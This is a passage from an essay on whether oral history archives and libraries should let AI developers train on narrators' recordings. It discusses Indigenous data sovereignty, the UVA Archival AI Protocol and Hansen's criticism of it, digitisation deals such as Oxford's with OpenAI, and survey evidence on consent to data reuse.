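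There is a real need for better speech recognition. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from five large companies and found that they made about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Such errors affect people who dictate messages or depend on captions.

Speech recognition models are trained on recordings matched to accurate transcripts, and many of the archive's transcripts were not accurate enough. African American Language, the linguists' term for the variety of English that many of the narrators speak, has its own grammar. "I been cleaned up the kitchen" means the speaker cleaned it long ago, so a transcriber who "corrects" the verb changes the meaning. In some transcripts, the team found, a speaker had said "it was so many of us" and someone had replaced the first two words with "there were". Team members revised transcripts, matched sentences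 to their place in the audio and marked seven grammatical features. Students had to recognise the features with at least 90 per cent proficiency before marking them. The team found 8,763 examples of the features in 220 interviews, but only 82 of "been" as used in the kitchen sentence.

That last number affects what the narrators could ask for. The developer of a general model would barely notice the loss of one interview, but examples are scarce here, and a few dozen refusals might noticeably harm the model. Because the narrators' contribution is worth more than usual, there is more reason to treat them as partners, though a team in a hurry also has more reason to avoid asking them.

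Simmons and colleagues have mixed views on consent. They see narrators' existing consent as an advantage of public oral history collections because it saves linguists work, and they contrast this with copying speech from the web, which raises privacy concerns. By the end of the article they are less comfortable. They write that oral historians have made privacy commitments to narrators, and that automated methods may yet reveal other information embedded in the interviews. Many of their colleagues worry about treating archives as "data farms". The project has led the oral history program to review its consent forms and explore agreements that would honour its obligations while allowing for the use of AI. New forms will help future narrators but not someone who signed an old one in 1978.

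Two details in the article suggest that narrators might have views on how their interviews are reused, if someone asked them. Some narrators want their speech polished on the page, and the program's staff comply. Restoring the original grammar makes better training data, but it overrides the narrator's request. Keeping two versions, with the polished one on the website, would fix this. The linguists also suggest that a narrator who uses few features of African American Language might have a negative attitude towards being African American. They say that researchers should use such analysis only alongside other evidence, but a woman who agreed to talk about the civil rights movement still did not agree to have her racial pride judged.

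Benefit to the community does change what is owed. It answers the complaint that volunteers give and strangers profit, and it makes a narrator more likely to say yes, but it doesn't replace finding out whether she would. Better recognition of Black speech will also make it cheaper to monitor Black people's telephone calls, and a veteran of the civil rights movement whom the police once spied on may weigh that differently from a linguist. The benefit is worth mentioning when asking a living narrator for permission. If the narrator has died, a clear benefit to people like her, together with their advice, is probably the best justification available.

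### Collective authority

Indigenous scholars and archivists argue that communities should control some material, whatever individuals have agreed to. *AI Reflections* (UBC CTLT Indigenous Initiatives, 2025), from a teaching centre at the University of British Columbia, defines Indigenous data as all data about or from Indigenous peoples, or collected from their territories. It adds that these peoples never gave up sovereignty over that data.

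The best-known statement of this position is the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance issued in 2019. They respond to an earlier set called FAIR, which asks scientists to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about making reuse easy, and does not ask who benefits or who decided. As Carroll and colleagues explained in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020), the letters stand for:

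- collective benefit, so that Indigenous peoples gain from the use of their data;
- authority to control, so that they govern it through their own institutions;
- responsibility, so that people who work with the data show how their work supports the community;
- ethics, so that the community's own values guide judgements of harm and benefit, including harm from future uses.

Under the last principle, custodians should also record where data came from, why it was collected, and any limits on secondary use. The 1988 release form, kept in a filing cabinet, does not meet this requirement.

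One argument for collective control is that certain knowledge was never one person's to give. According to the Oral History Association's page for *The Oral History Review*, the journal's fall 2026 issue treats Mi'kmaw oral history as living law. An elder who recites a law on tape does not become its owner. Harm can also be collective, as it was for the Havasupai. And speakers of a small language have seen outsiders collect it before. *Seeking Indigenous Data Sovereignty in the Age of Data Scraping* (2026), about a digital archive of Indigenous language, relates the copying of archives for language models to older, extractive ways of documenting languages. People who support collective control can still see benefits in AI. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and AI* (2025), a set of slides from British Columbia's library association (BCLA), lists the transcription of oral histories in Indigenous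 languages among them.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put collective control into practice. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, and holds decades of recordings in te reo, the Māori language. In 2018 it ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading sentences aloud. As Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022, about 2,500 people produced 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used it to build speech recognition for te reo. The contributors made the recordings for a speech project run by their own people, so the problem of a changed purpose hardly arose.

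Te Hiku wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, under which it looks after the data without claiming to own it. It did not publish the data for anyone to use, because large technology companies would have been best placed to profit from it. Other organisations get access only if they agree to respect Māori values, keep within what the contributors consented to, and pass any benefits back to Māori. "Māori values" may seem vague to a developer as a contract term, but this is tolerable when the developer has a continuing relationship with the guardian and can ask what the term means.

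The licence binds only people who need Te Hiku's permission. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. OpenAI counted 1,381 hours of Māori in that audio, more than four times what the competition had produced. Members of Te Hiku's team objected the next year that nobody had asked Māori. Oral historians are implicated too, because several projects at the 2024 symposium used or tested Whisper for their own transcripts.

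### Who speaks for a community

Te Hiku can say whom it answers to. A tribe with an elected council usually can too, although members may dispute the council's decisions. Most groups of narrators have no comparable body. African American Language has an estimated thirty million native speakers, and nobody can sign a licence on their behalf. The Florida project works with the African American community in Putnam County, whose members can give good advice about their own history but have no authority over an interview with a civil rights veteran in Mississippi.

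The association's task force defines a community as people who share a place, an experience or a degree of ownership of the content. By that definition, the woman of 1988 is part of three communities (her town, the families of mill workers and people with her illness), and they could easily disagree. Collective authority is convincing where people already accept an institution and can replace its leaders. Elsewhere, a developer who claims community approval may have found only a few agreeable people, and it would be more honest to call the process consultation.

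If the leaders of a legitimate community want to license a collection and a narrator from that community refuses, her refusal should stand for her own interview. CARE's authority principle supports this because it recognises both individual and collective rights to consent.

The decision is harder when the narrator is willing and the community objects. A woman might describe being beaten by a respected leader and want her account known as widely as possible. The leader's allies may control the body that speaks for the community, and they have a strong reason to call the story private. The task force wants community stipulations to outrank the interests of researchers and institutions, but it does not put them above the narrator. When it proposes levels of access, it names the narrator first, then her family and associates, then the community and finally researchers. That order seems right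 for the story of her own life. If she also sang a ceremonial song that only certain people may hear, the community would have good reason to object to the song's release, and the archive can close that part of the tape.

A language is harder to divide among its speakers. Suppose a technology company offers to buy voice recordings from speakers of te reo. Each speaker is free to sell, and no single voice is enough to build a speech recogniser. Once 2,500 people have sold, the company can build one, and the community has lost any chance to set terms, even though nobody overruled it. Workers who bargain one at a time with a large employer have the same problem, and unions are the usual answer. This is the best argument for a collective licence. It gives a speaker a good reason to let Te Hiku negotiate for her, but it does not justify forbidding her to sell recordings of her own voice.

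Historians have a different worry, that narrators and communities with a permanent say may use it to suppress conclusions they dislike, and much of history consists of such conclusions. The association's statement guards against this by letting users of an interview disagree with the narrator, as long as they cite their evidence and do not distort her words. Narrators therefore keep a say over where the interview goes but cannot veto a historian's interpretation of it.

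The neighbour in the 1988 interview has less protection. The task force asks interviewers to consider the third parties a narrator discusses, and it recognises that people who never took part have rights. But the neighbour was never part of the relationship that justifies going back to the woman, and neither the interviewer nor the library has contact details for them.

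## Whether archives should release their holdings for training

An AI company can copy the 1988 interview from the library's website without asking, but it needs the custodian's help to get material that exists only on paper or tape. In *Joining Forces*, an announcement from the University of Virginia (UVA) Library, head librarian Leo Lo says companies have been asking research libraries for unpublished letters, photographs, oral histories and manuscript drafts. Lo thinks archives should normally refuse to let anyone train general models on such material. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors who want their work to benefit the public, thinks a policy like that goes against what libraries are for.

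### Free scanning in return for training data

In the typical offer to a library, as Lo described it in Library Journal's *Archiving with AI*, a company pays to digitise the library's material and in return, depending on the deal, gets the data to train its models. Libraries are tempted because scanning is slow. According to KPBS's *Boston Public Library aims to increase access to a vast historic archive* (2025), scanning 300 to 400 pages by hand takes about an hour. At that rate, a million pages would take one person roughly a year and a half.

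In 2025, Boston accepted OpenAI's help paying to digitise government documents dating back to the early 1800s. It got good terms. The documents are out of copyright, OpenAI has no exclusive rights, and people who once had to visit Boston to read them will be able to search them from anywhere. But the collection includes oral histories, and the lack of copyright doesn't show what the people in them expected.

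Oxford's deal caused more trouble. In February 2025 its Bodleian Libraries began a pilot funded by OpenAI, which included scanning about 125,000 images of old doctoral theses. The library's *Bodleian Digitisation Research project* describes the work and lists research questions about scanning and cataloguing, but doesn't mention training OpenAI's models. In September 2026 the *Guardian* reported on internal documents showing that the scans had gone into OpenAI's training set. The News International's *Oxford gives OpenAI access to Bodleian Library for AI training* (2026) relays that report and the university's reply. Oxford denied hiding anything. It said that the material was modest in scale and out of copyright, and that the library would publish the scans itself. Some staff, including members of the library's governance committee, worried about its reputation. Three days later Bodleian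 Libraries (2026) issued an AI policy after a long consultation, promising clear information about how the library lets others use its collections. The complaint was mostly about candour, since century-old theses are unlikely to hurt anyone living.

A library can also give away training rights without noticing. Suppose the library with the 1988 tape sends four hundred decaying cassettes to a firm that will digitise them free. The librarian, thinking about the cassettes, signs the firm's standard contract, which lets it keep a copy of every file and use the files however it likes. If the firm trains a model on them years later, or sells them to someone who does, the library cannot object under the contract. Lo (2026), in *Memory Without Origin*, writes that in such cases the damage happens "when the institution ships the boxes". Libraries that put scans into a shared repository run the same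 risk, because the repository's terms then govern what others may do with the scans.

Some libraries have negotiated one-time payments from Google for access to books it had not yet scanned. In *The Cost of Open by Default in the AI Era*, library technologist Rosalyn Metz calls this short-sighted, because a company reuses the data each time it builds a model and so gets a perpetual licence for a single fee.

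Lo (2026), *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit*, recommends negotiating digitisation and training as two separate agreements. Its sample clause lets a vendor use the material only to deliver the service and forbids it to keep anything after the contract ends. This is sound advice for any library, whatever its view of training. But the library may lose free scanning, since a company that can't train on the scans has much less reason to pay for them.

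### Lo's case for refusing by default

Lo builds his argument on two professional doctrines. Under the first, a librarian lets a user consult something unless there is a specific harm. The second requires an institution to give a positive reason before it does something permanent to its collections. Archivists already follow this second doctrine when they decide whether to discard records or return sacred objects to a tribe. They also borrow a principle from conservators, who avoid doing anything to an object that their successors could not undo.

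Lo puts training under the second doctrine. He argues that an archive cannot remove its material from a model with present methods, and that it will never be able to inspect most of the products built on that model. He asks readers to imagine knowing that a community lost its land in 1887, and knowing the terms of the broken agreement, without being able to say which record established it. Nobody could check or contest such a claim. He thinks archives exist so that people need not rely on such knowledge.

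Lo's best example is the holdings that Indigenous communities gave UVA. He told The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, in November 2026 that those communities might later ask the library to withdraw the material. If someone had already trained a model on it, the library could not really comply. Training would therefore leave the library unable to meet its obligation to those communities, and this argument doesn't depend on any theory about knowledge and its origins.

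### The decision path

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (2026), which Lo wrote, turns the argument into a procedure. It covers material an archive owns, including tapes nobody has digitised. It leaves out material on deposit, which the archive holds for someone else, and public domain material that no donor agreement, community practice or ethical restriction governs. When a request arrives, staff go through five steps:

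1. They check that the archive has the necessary rights and that no promise to a donor or community rules the use out. If they are unsure, they decline or find out more.
2. They classify the request as retrieval and analysis or as training.
3. They can approve retrieval in principle if the archive can remove its data and shut the system down, the answers link back to the original items, the project serves research, teaching or something similar, and staff handle sensitive material according to policy.
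4. For training, they ask whether the developer can trace outputs to particular items in practice, and whether the archive can keep real control over further use. If either answer is no, they refuse by default.
5. Before agreeing to anything, they confirm that they could explain the decision to donors and the public, and they record it.

An archive can therefore build a search tool that cites its sources, or transcribe oral histories with software on its own machines. It can also approve a narrow model trained mainly on its own collections. The Protocol's main presumption is against broad commercial training, although staff may make an exception if they document their reasons.

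The archive also claims a "Right to Stop". For a narrow model, it would seek the power to have the model destroyed. Lo accepts that no company is likely to agree to this for a large model trained on many sources. In that case, the archive can only demand that the company stop using the material in new training and remove it from any search index, while the finished model stays in use.

The release form for the 1988 tape refers to scholarly and educational purposes, and under the toolkit, staff should not treat such broad old wording as permission to train. They should send the form to a lawyer and refuse the request in the meantime. They needn't contact the woman, because refusing gives nobody new rights over her interview. This is convenient for the library, but a narrator who would have been delighted to help train a model may never hear of the request.

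### From control to accountability

Lo launched the Protocol in January 2026 under the slogan "No access without control", according to UVA Library's *Protecting what remains*. A February summary in the university's repository used the same phrase. Hansen attacked the word "control" on 16 March. A later record from the University of Virginia (2026), submitted on 22 March, uses the phrase "institutional accountability" instead, though it and the February summary both describe Version 1.1, dated 27 January. In April, Lo gave the core rule as "no access without accountability", but Cowen (2026), in *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material*, quotes Tulane's dean of libraries using the old slogan that same month.

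The timing suggests a response to criticism, though nobody at UVA has said so. Lo describes accountability as the continuing ability to act for donors and communities, rather than ownership or market leverage. That is a more attractive reason for the policy, but the policy has hardly changed. An archive must still have contractual power over the developer, and the presumption against broad commercial training remains.

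Other libraries have joined through a shorter document, UVA Library's *Statement of Shared Practice* (2026). Those that sign it commit themselves to:

- classify each request as retrieval, fine-tuning (adapting an existing model), general training or evaluation;
- treat payment for digitisation and rights to train as separate agreements;
- find out whether a system can trace its outputs to sources and remove material;
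- prefer retrieval;
- apply a presumption against broad commercial training where tracing and control are unrealistic;
- share the general terms of the offers they receive, leaving out prices.

The twelve founding libraries were all at American universities, including Virginia, Duke, Northwestern, Rice and Florida. By November Lo counted more than twenty signatories, and the National University of Singapore had just joined. The Statement applies to archives and special collections but not to widely held books. It is voluntary, and signatories can still approve any request. It does not change existing digitisation deals, so it does not affect copies that companies already hold. According to UVA Library's *Frequently asked questions about the AI Statement of Shared Practice*, the Statement expires on 3 April 2027 unless the signatories renew it.

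The shared record of offers may be the most useful part, because without it each library knows only its own contract, while a company that has negotiated with forty libraries knows what each one accepted.

### Hansen's case for access

*Library and Archives 101*, Hansen's Authors Alliance essay, opens with a quiz about what a librarian should do when a patron requests an item. The options are to demand a contract about attribution, allow only uses the institution's leaders approve of, require the patron to stop and forget everything on request, or lend the item. The first three are unkind summaries of the Protocol, and the joke works because no librarian would choose them for a human reader.

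Hansen argues that libraries have long refused to treat people differently based on how they plan to use a book. Commercial uses are often hard to identify, and a library that tried would have to monitor all its users. Many of the archives belong to public universities, so judging requesters by their purposes could also raise free speech problems. He also thinks asking for payment creates a bad incentive. Material that is free online has no bargaining value, so a library hoping for a deal has a reason to keep its collections offline, where nobody else can use them.

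Hansen does not object to limiting the bots that overload library websites, because those limits apply whatever the visitor's purpose. He would rather libraries copied Wikipedia's parent foundation, which sells companies a convenient feed of its articles while everyone else still reads them free. His own organisation has since begun building something similar. *Northeastern Library, Partners Receive Grant to Deliver AI-Enabled Access to Digital Books* (Vautour, 2026) describes a five-year, $5 million project with HathiTrust, a nonprofit that stores 19 million digitised volumes. The project will supply text for research and for specialised language models, but only for lawful, noncommercial uses in the public interest. Copyright may leave the partners little choice, but this restriction sorts users by purpose and shows how hard it is to avoid doing so.

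He accepts that some material is sensitive, and has advised on collections where just opening them could expose living people to physical harm. He also accepts that AI has changed the risks, for example by making it easier to identify people in anonymous records, and that archives should reassess what they have put online. He respects donors' embargoes, and criticises a Michigan court ruling that put a state public records law above one. But he opposes closing whole collections because of the technology a user has chosen, when the danger lies in particular documents.

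The two men therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Thomas Padilla, a librarian at the University of Nebraska, started an online discussion of both documents. In *Tech Company GLAM collection training requests*, Padilla (2026) found Hansen more persuasive but would still allow exceptions for Indigenous data and oral histories. Under those exceptions, Lo's position would apply to the 1988 interview.

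### Reading or disposal

Lo's argument depends on training being something the archive does, rather than something a user does. The UVA library calls training a "disposition decision", the archivists' term for settling what finally happens to records. The comparison is strained, because the archive still has the tape afterwards. Hansen compares training to the way scholars absorb facts that they can no longer trace to a source. Permanence doesn't distinguish training from scholarship either, because an archive can't recall a biography that has been sold or make a historian forget a letter.

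But a reader who doubts the biography can follow its notes back to the letter. Alison Mudditt, who runs the open-access science publisher PLOS, shares much of Hansen's outlook and is glad that developers train on PLOS articles. But in The Scholarly Kitchen's *What AI Asks of Open Access* (2026), she points out that when an article is corrected or retracted, the weights of a model trained on it don't automatically change. She also notes that Hansen is writing about custodians of other people's material, who have obligations to donors and communities that a publisher does not.

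A publishing licence seems a closer comparison than either reading or disposal. The archive keeps the original, gives a company a complete copy under contract, and can't recall what the company distributes. Archivists neither grant such licences automatically, as they would a seat in the reading room, nor start from a presumption against them. So Lo is right that archives should decide deliberately whether to allow training on unpublished holdings, but this alone doesn't show that they should usually refuse.

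### A standard nobody can meet

Researchers have methods for estimating how much one training document contributed to a particular output. Hansen describes the results as informed guesses, unlike a citation, and suspects that exact tracing is impossible in principle. If so, an archive that makes tracing a condition of training has in effect banned training. He suggests that the drafters of such a condition wanted to block a use they disliked.

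Lo accepts the technical point that developers can log what went into training but can trace an answer to its source only in a retrieval system. He draws the opposite conclusion, that an irreversible act calls for a higher standard than current technology can meet. If archives have to refuse as a result, he calls that "the standard working". He would revise the standard if tracing improved.

Both sides therefore agree that the rule in effect bans most general training for now. Tracing is a poor reason for a ban when the worry is about the people in the records. Perfect citations would not make it right to go ahead if the woman of 1988 had said no to training, and if she had said yes, the lack of citations would matter to historians but would hardly wrong her. A better test is what the archive told its narrators and donors, which staff already apply at the first step of the Protocol.

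### Who bears the cost

Companies have lawyers who can negotiate over formal agreements and the right to destroy a model, but Hansen expects graduate students and small projects to give up. Lo answers that anyone may still read, download, quote and teach from the collections, and researchers may analyse them by computer under the archive's supervision.

The paperwork partly supports Hansen. A reviewer who is unsure how to classify a request asks five questions and treats the request as training if any answer is "yes" or "unknown". The first question is whether the tool sends material to a server the institution doesn't control. Most researchers without their own computing equipment would have to say yes, even if the service had promised to keep nothing. The Qualitative Data Repository accepts such a promise for its less restricted data, which seems more sensible.

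Rules also mostly restrict the people who follow them. Hansen had written that the national library of the Netherlands was withholding collections from commercial developers while giving them to GPT-NL, a Dutch model with government backing. Steven Claeyssens, a curator there, corrected him in Padilla's discussion. The library offers its public domain material to everyone. Its agreements with publishers let it put copyrighted newspapers online for private use and research, but not for AI training. GPT-NL's developers asked what they could use and kept to the answer, while large commercial companies seem to have copied some of the newspapers anyway. Claeyssens was defending control, because publishers who see their terms broken may stop letting the library put their newspapers online. His account also fits Hansen's prediction that honest researchers would hold back while others carried on.

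Open access may also discourage donations. Metz reviewed a donor's contract that forbids both training on the material and chatbots that imitate the author. The only ways she could think of to guarantee this were to take the papers off the public web or make every visitor sign a waiver. She fears that people will stop donating if libraries can't give them guarantees. Future historians would then have fewer papers to study, and would never know which ones they had missed.

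A preference for retrieval can also disadvantage the people an archive most wants to help. For example, the University of Florida's work on recognising African American speech needs software that learns from the recorded interviews, and a system that looks up documents can't do that. Under the Protocol, a model trained mainly on these interviews might count as narrow, provided the archive could shut it down. Releasing it for everyone to use would benefit more people, but it would also be harder to approve, because it would count as external use and face the stricter test.

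### Whether the law can deal with it afterwards

Hansen thinks an archive punishes the wrong person if it closes its oral histories because someone might use the voices to make fake recordings. Laws on fraud, defamation and the commercial use of someone's likeness already apply to the person who makes a fake, and an archivist can't tell in advance which reader will make one. Hansen is largely right about deliberate misuse when the culprit can be identified.

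The law is much less help with the other worries. American defamation law doesn't protect the dead, which leaves out the husband in the 1988 interview. The neighbour could complain only after learning that a model had repeated the story and working out where it came from. *Research Library Collections and AI* (2026), a policy note from the Association of Research Libraries, warns that there are few legal barriers to harmful misuse of health data and other sensitive information. It also cites, with approval, the position that training on copyrighted works is fair use, meaning lawful without the owner's permission. If that is correct, a copyright claim would not stop the training. And if a library has promised a narrator that it won't license her interview for training, handing over the file breaks that promise, and a later lawsuit against a user of the model would not undo that.

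### What retrieval does to the people described

Lo prefers retrieval, and Hansen welcomes it, because it keeps the link between an answer and its source. That link can be dangerous for someone who never wanted to be in the record. In *Provenance Without Context*, the blogger metaarchivist reports that after the German newspaper *Die Zeit* put an AI-assisted search tool over a set of historical records, people typed in family names and looked up their neighbours.

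The same could happen in the small town of the 1988 interview. The neighbour would probably never appear in the output of a model trained on the transcript along with millions of other pages, but a good retrieval system would find the story in seconds, give the name, and link to the exact minute of the tape. Staff should catch this when they check for sensitive material under the Protocol, but only if somebody has listened to the recording. Ingrid Mason, of the National Museum of Australia, argued in Padilla's discussion for more use of mediated access, in which an archive makes material available on negotiated terms. To protect the neighbour, the library could close those few minutes of the tape and remove the passage from the online transcript before connecting the interview to any AI system.

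## What people object to when their material is reused

Lo, Hansen, and the doctors and ethicists who argue about patient records all have to guess what people would mind. Medical researchers have asked people directly, though mostly about blood, tissue and genetic data, and often before commercial chatbots existed. Surveys on AI training are newer and smaller. The answers help separate objections that people often conflate when arguing about consent. Someone may dislike what the material is used for, who receives it, or that a company profits from it. Others worry that strangers will recognise them, and some object only that nobody told them.

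### When researchers went back and asked

The consent forms for Adult Changes in Thought, a long-running study of ageing and dementia in Seattle, were written before the National Institutes of Health began requiring researchers to put genetic data into dbGaP, a database shared with other scientists. The researchers therefore asked the members for consent again. Ludman and colleagues reported in 2010 that 1,159 of the 1,340 eligible members, or 86 per cent, agreed. Of the 365 of them the team then surveyed, 69 per cent said it was very important to them that someone had asked. Forty per cent said an opt-out, in which researchers go ahead unless a person objects, would have been unacceptable, while 67 per cent said the same of being told only afterwards and 70 per cent of not being told at all.

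The 86 per cent agreement rate does not prove that asking was a waste of money, because the people who said yes also said the question mattered, and many of them would have objected to the same use if they had not been asked. The small gap between 67 and 70 per cent shows that these people wanted a chance to refuse, and that news too late to act on made almost no difference to them. The survey gives some support to asking again and, since 60 per cent did not call an opt-out unacceptable, to notice with a right to refuse. It gives very little support to using the data on a committee's approval alone. However, the survey left out everyone who had refused, and its respondents had just been asked politely by researchers they knew, which probably made them think well of being asked.

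Asking is harder once a study has ended. Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, describe an attempt to get the same permission from 2,471 people in three finished lung cancer studies in Detroit. The university's review board let the researchers submit data from the 627 who had died without asking anyone. Of the 1,833 people the team tried to reach, 42.3 per cent gave written consent, 37 per cent could not be found, 13.7 per cent promised to return the form but never did, 5.3 per cent refused, and the rest were too ill. Among those who gave a definite answer, about 11 per cent refused, almost the same as in Seattle.

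The exercise cost about $47.60 for each person the team tried to reach. At that price, asking everyone whose records went into Foresight would cost about $2.7 billion, although a health service that already sends its patients messages could do it for much less. In nearly half of the sampled call logs that recorded any conversation, the person had forgotten being in the study, so not everyone has a firm idea of what researchers may do with their blood.

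The team reached 72 per cent of white participants but only 56 per cent of Black participants. Among those who answered, responses did not detectably differ by race. A rule that excluded everyone who could not be found would therefore under-represent Black patients for reasons unrelated to their wishes. That is a fair argument for letting a committee decide about people who cannot be found, but it does not justify failing to ask those who can.

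How many people appear to object also depends on how researchers treat silence. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which people made real decisions about the reuse of health records. Where people had to opt in, 84 per cent did so overall. One study tried both methods with Australian parents, asking to use their children's vaccination and hospital records. In one group 21 per cent opted in, and in the other 95.6 per cent did not opt out. If the two groups were alike, about 4 per cent of parents cared enough to refuse, 21 per cent cared enough to agree, and the other three-quarters would have done nothing under either method. Their silence is little evidence of either support or objection. Across the review, people who opted in tended to be richer and better educated than those who did not. An opt-out is therefore attractive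 for medical research that needs data on everyone, provided nobody describes silence as consent.

### The purpose and the profit

The clearest evidence that people care about purpose comes from work on biobanks, which store tissue and medical information for research. In *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,599 adults, a sample chosen to represent the United States. They described an imaginary biobank whose committee would check every study for good design, privacy and benefit to society. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents said they would donate for any study the biobank allowed, without being asked again. The researchers call this blanket consent, though it amounts to broad consent because the committee reviews each study.

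Next they asked the same question about seven purposes that some people find troubling. Willingness fell to 49.5 per cent if researchers might use the sample to develop safer abortion methods, 55.2 per cent for patents and company profits, 56.5 per cent for vaccine research that might involve making biological weapons, and 58.1 per cent for a search for genes linked to violence. It fell by about four points for growing human organs in pigs and for research on the origins of ethnic groups, and did not fall for stem cells carrying the donor's genetic code. Of the 1,083 people who were willing at first, 762 were unwilling in at least one case.

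These people knew that a committee would look after their privacy, but their answers still changed with the purpose of the research. The committee could not have helped them, since it would presumably approve a well-designed study of abortion methods. This is a weakness in the view that review can replace consent. But the figure of 762 is probably higher than the number who would object unprompted, because hearing seven worrying possibilities in a row suggests to people that worry is a reasonable response.

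The fall of 13 points over patents and profits is striking because the question reminded people that most new drugs come from commercial companies. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* reports an experiment on the resale of personal data, and its results suggest that people care about more than who sees their information. Some of the objection to profit may be about how the money is shared. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, a survey that 199 people completed, 64.3 per cent were comfortable with their medical information being used to build AI tools and 83.4 per cent thought they should be compensated for it, so at least 95 people gave both answers. A payment or a cheaper product might satisfy them, but paying someone who objects to abortion research would more likely insult them.

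The biobank researchers also asked the same sample to judge five consent policies, and the two extremes were the least popular (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016, *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*).

| Policy | Found it unacceptable | Chose it as the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent | 43.6% | 37.8% |
| Broad consent, with a warning that some research may trouble donors | 28.1% | 4.2% |
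| Broad consent, with news of current projects and a right to withdraw | 29.2% | 6.2% |
| Broad consent, except for types of research the donor rules out | 34.9% | 6.8% |
| New consent for every study | 43.0% | 45.0% |

The wording influenced these answers. The description of consent for every study warned that many studies might become impossible, which would tend to make that option less popular. The available options also matter. De Vries and colleagues cite a review in which slight majorities supported broad consent when it was the only option, but only a minority favoured it when there were others. A third of the people who said they would donate under broad consent also called it an unacceptable policy, so willingness to donate does not always mean approval.

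A compromise that includes a right to withdraw works better for a biobank, which can destroy a sample, than for a developer that has already trained its model. Letting people rule out certain uses in advance is easier to adopt. An archive could add one line to its consent form that lets narrators accept every use except training general commercial models.

### The recipient and the risk of exposure

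People can object more to a new researcher using their material than to the original researcher using it for a new purpose. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58 per cent of volunteers were happy for the original researcher to use their DNA again to study the same disease without contacting them. The figure was 44 per cent for a different disease, 31 per cent for a different researcher studying the same disease, and 26 per cent if both changed. Training by an outside company usually changes both the purpose and the recipient, so this is some of the better evidence for asking people again.

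In the focus groups described in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, patients were also more concerned about consent when their information might go to third parties than when their own care team used it. Some assumed that agreeing to treatment already covered analysis by AI, and others wanted to be asked every time.

In *Measuring Privacy*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2016) gave 569 people a series of short scenarios, varying who received the information and what they did with it. Both strongly affected whether the use of sensitive information met people's expectations. Even respondents classed as unconcerned about privacy by a standard questionnaire judged, on average, that the scenarios fell short of what they expected. Martin and Nissenbaum also tested information that anyone can look up, such as voter registration, marital status,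 criminal standing and property ownership. According to the summary in The Living Library, they varied the recipient (such as a bank, an employer or a friend), the person concerned, and whether the information came from that person, the government or a data broker. A developer who says that the 1988 transcript was already online assumes that these details no longer matter once a record is public.

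Martin and Nissenbaum found that people largely agreed on which uses were inappropriate, so they argue that policy should rely less on individual choice. This supports the case for committee review, since a committee that knows what most people expect can apply those expectations without contacting each person. Review works less well for abortion research, where people hold opposed moral views and a committee can't infer a particular donor's view from the average.

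Some people knowingly accept exposure. Silent Spring Institute's *Participants in Personal Genome Project weigh the risks and benefits* describes volunteers who shared their genetic and health data after learning that the risks included effects on their relatives and use of the data for profit. Nearly all of them said they had joined to advance science. They were unusually keen, but their choice suggests that people will accept a risk they know about if they support the purpose. Researchers don't always disclose the risks. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed investigators, 14 of whom had gone back to participants for permission to use dbGaP. At least 32 per cent of those 14 had not warned participants that someone might identify them from the data, which makes the consent they obtained less meaningful than it appears.

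### Chat logs, posts and medical records

The most direct test of attitudes to AI training gave a different result. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate how appropriate it was for someone to share their conversations in 30 scenarios each. The scenarios varied randomly in recipient, purpose and five other details. Users rated sharing to train future AI models, one of eight purposes, much the same as sharing to improve their own experience. They also rated sharing with a big technology company much the same as sharing with a hospital. Ratings fell by about four points out of a hundred when users had not been informed, by two when personal details were left in, and by a little over one when the conversations were not anonymised.

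This gives only limited support to relying on notice and safeguards, or to concluding that people don't care what the data is for, because the effects were small. Users disliked nearly all the scenarios, and even one with every safeguard scored only about 41 out of 100. They also rated being informed no differently from being asked for consent, whereas two-thirds of the Seattle respondents had rejected notice after the fact. The scenarios left out what the user answered when asked, which may partly explain the difference. People may also have grown used to consent requests that they have to accept. Tran and colleagues allow that users may draw distinctions their scenarios did not capture, and thirty paragraphs with seven changing details are a lot to read carefully.

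Interviews give a better idea of the reasons. Gómez Ortega, Morales Ornelas and Genç (2025), in *Surrendering to Powerlesness*, talked to 20 Latin American Instagram users, half of them living in Europe, about Meta's plan to train AI on users' posts, using the participants' own posts as examples. What people found acceptable varied with how identifiable, private and specific the material was, and how much labour had gone into it. Labour is hardly a consideration for a blood sample, but it might be for a life story that took three afternoons to tell.

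Users in Europe could object through an online form, which was not available everywhere. Even a successful objection did not cover photographs and captions that other people posted about them, and the neighbour in the 1988 interview faces the same difficulty. Gómez Ortega and colleagues describe feelings of powerlessness, so leaving such a form blank does not necessarily mean that a person is content. No one can infer much from the number of refusals unless the right to refuse is easy to use and works.

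Patients are generally more favourable, but they want to be told. In the survey of 199 people, 91 per cent wanted to be notified if their medical information helped to build AI, so at least 110 were comfortable with the use and still wanted notice. The 21 patient advisers in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* strongly agreed that patients should be told how AI is used, but were close to neutral about needing an opt-out. They were mostly white and highly educated, and the questions concerned AI in treatment rather than training. *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors* (Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues, 2025) cites a government survey in which 20 to 40 per cent of the public were sceptical about AI in health research, partly because of data security and commercialisation. None of these figures specifically measures what patients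 think of a company training a general chatbot on their records, which would probably draw the most objections.

### What people say and what they do

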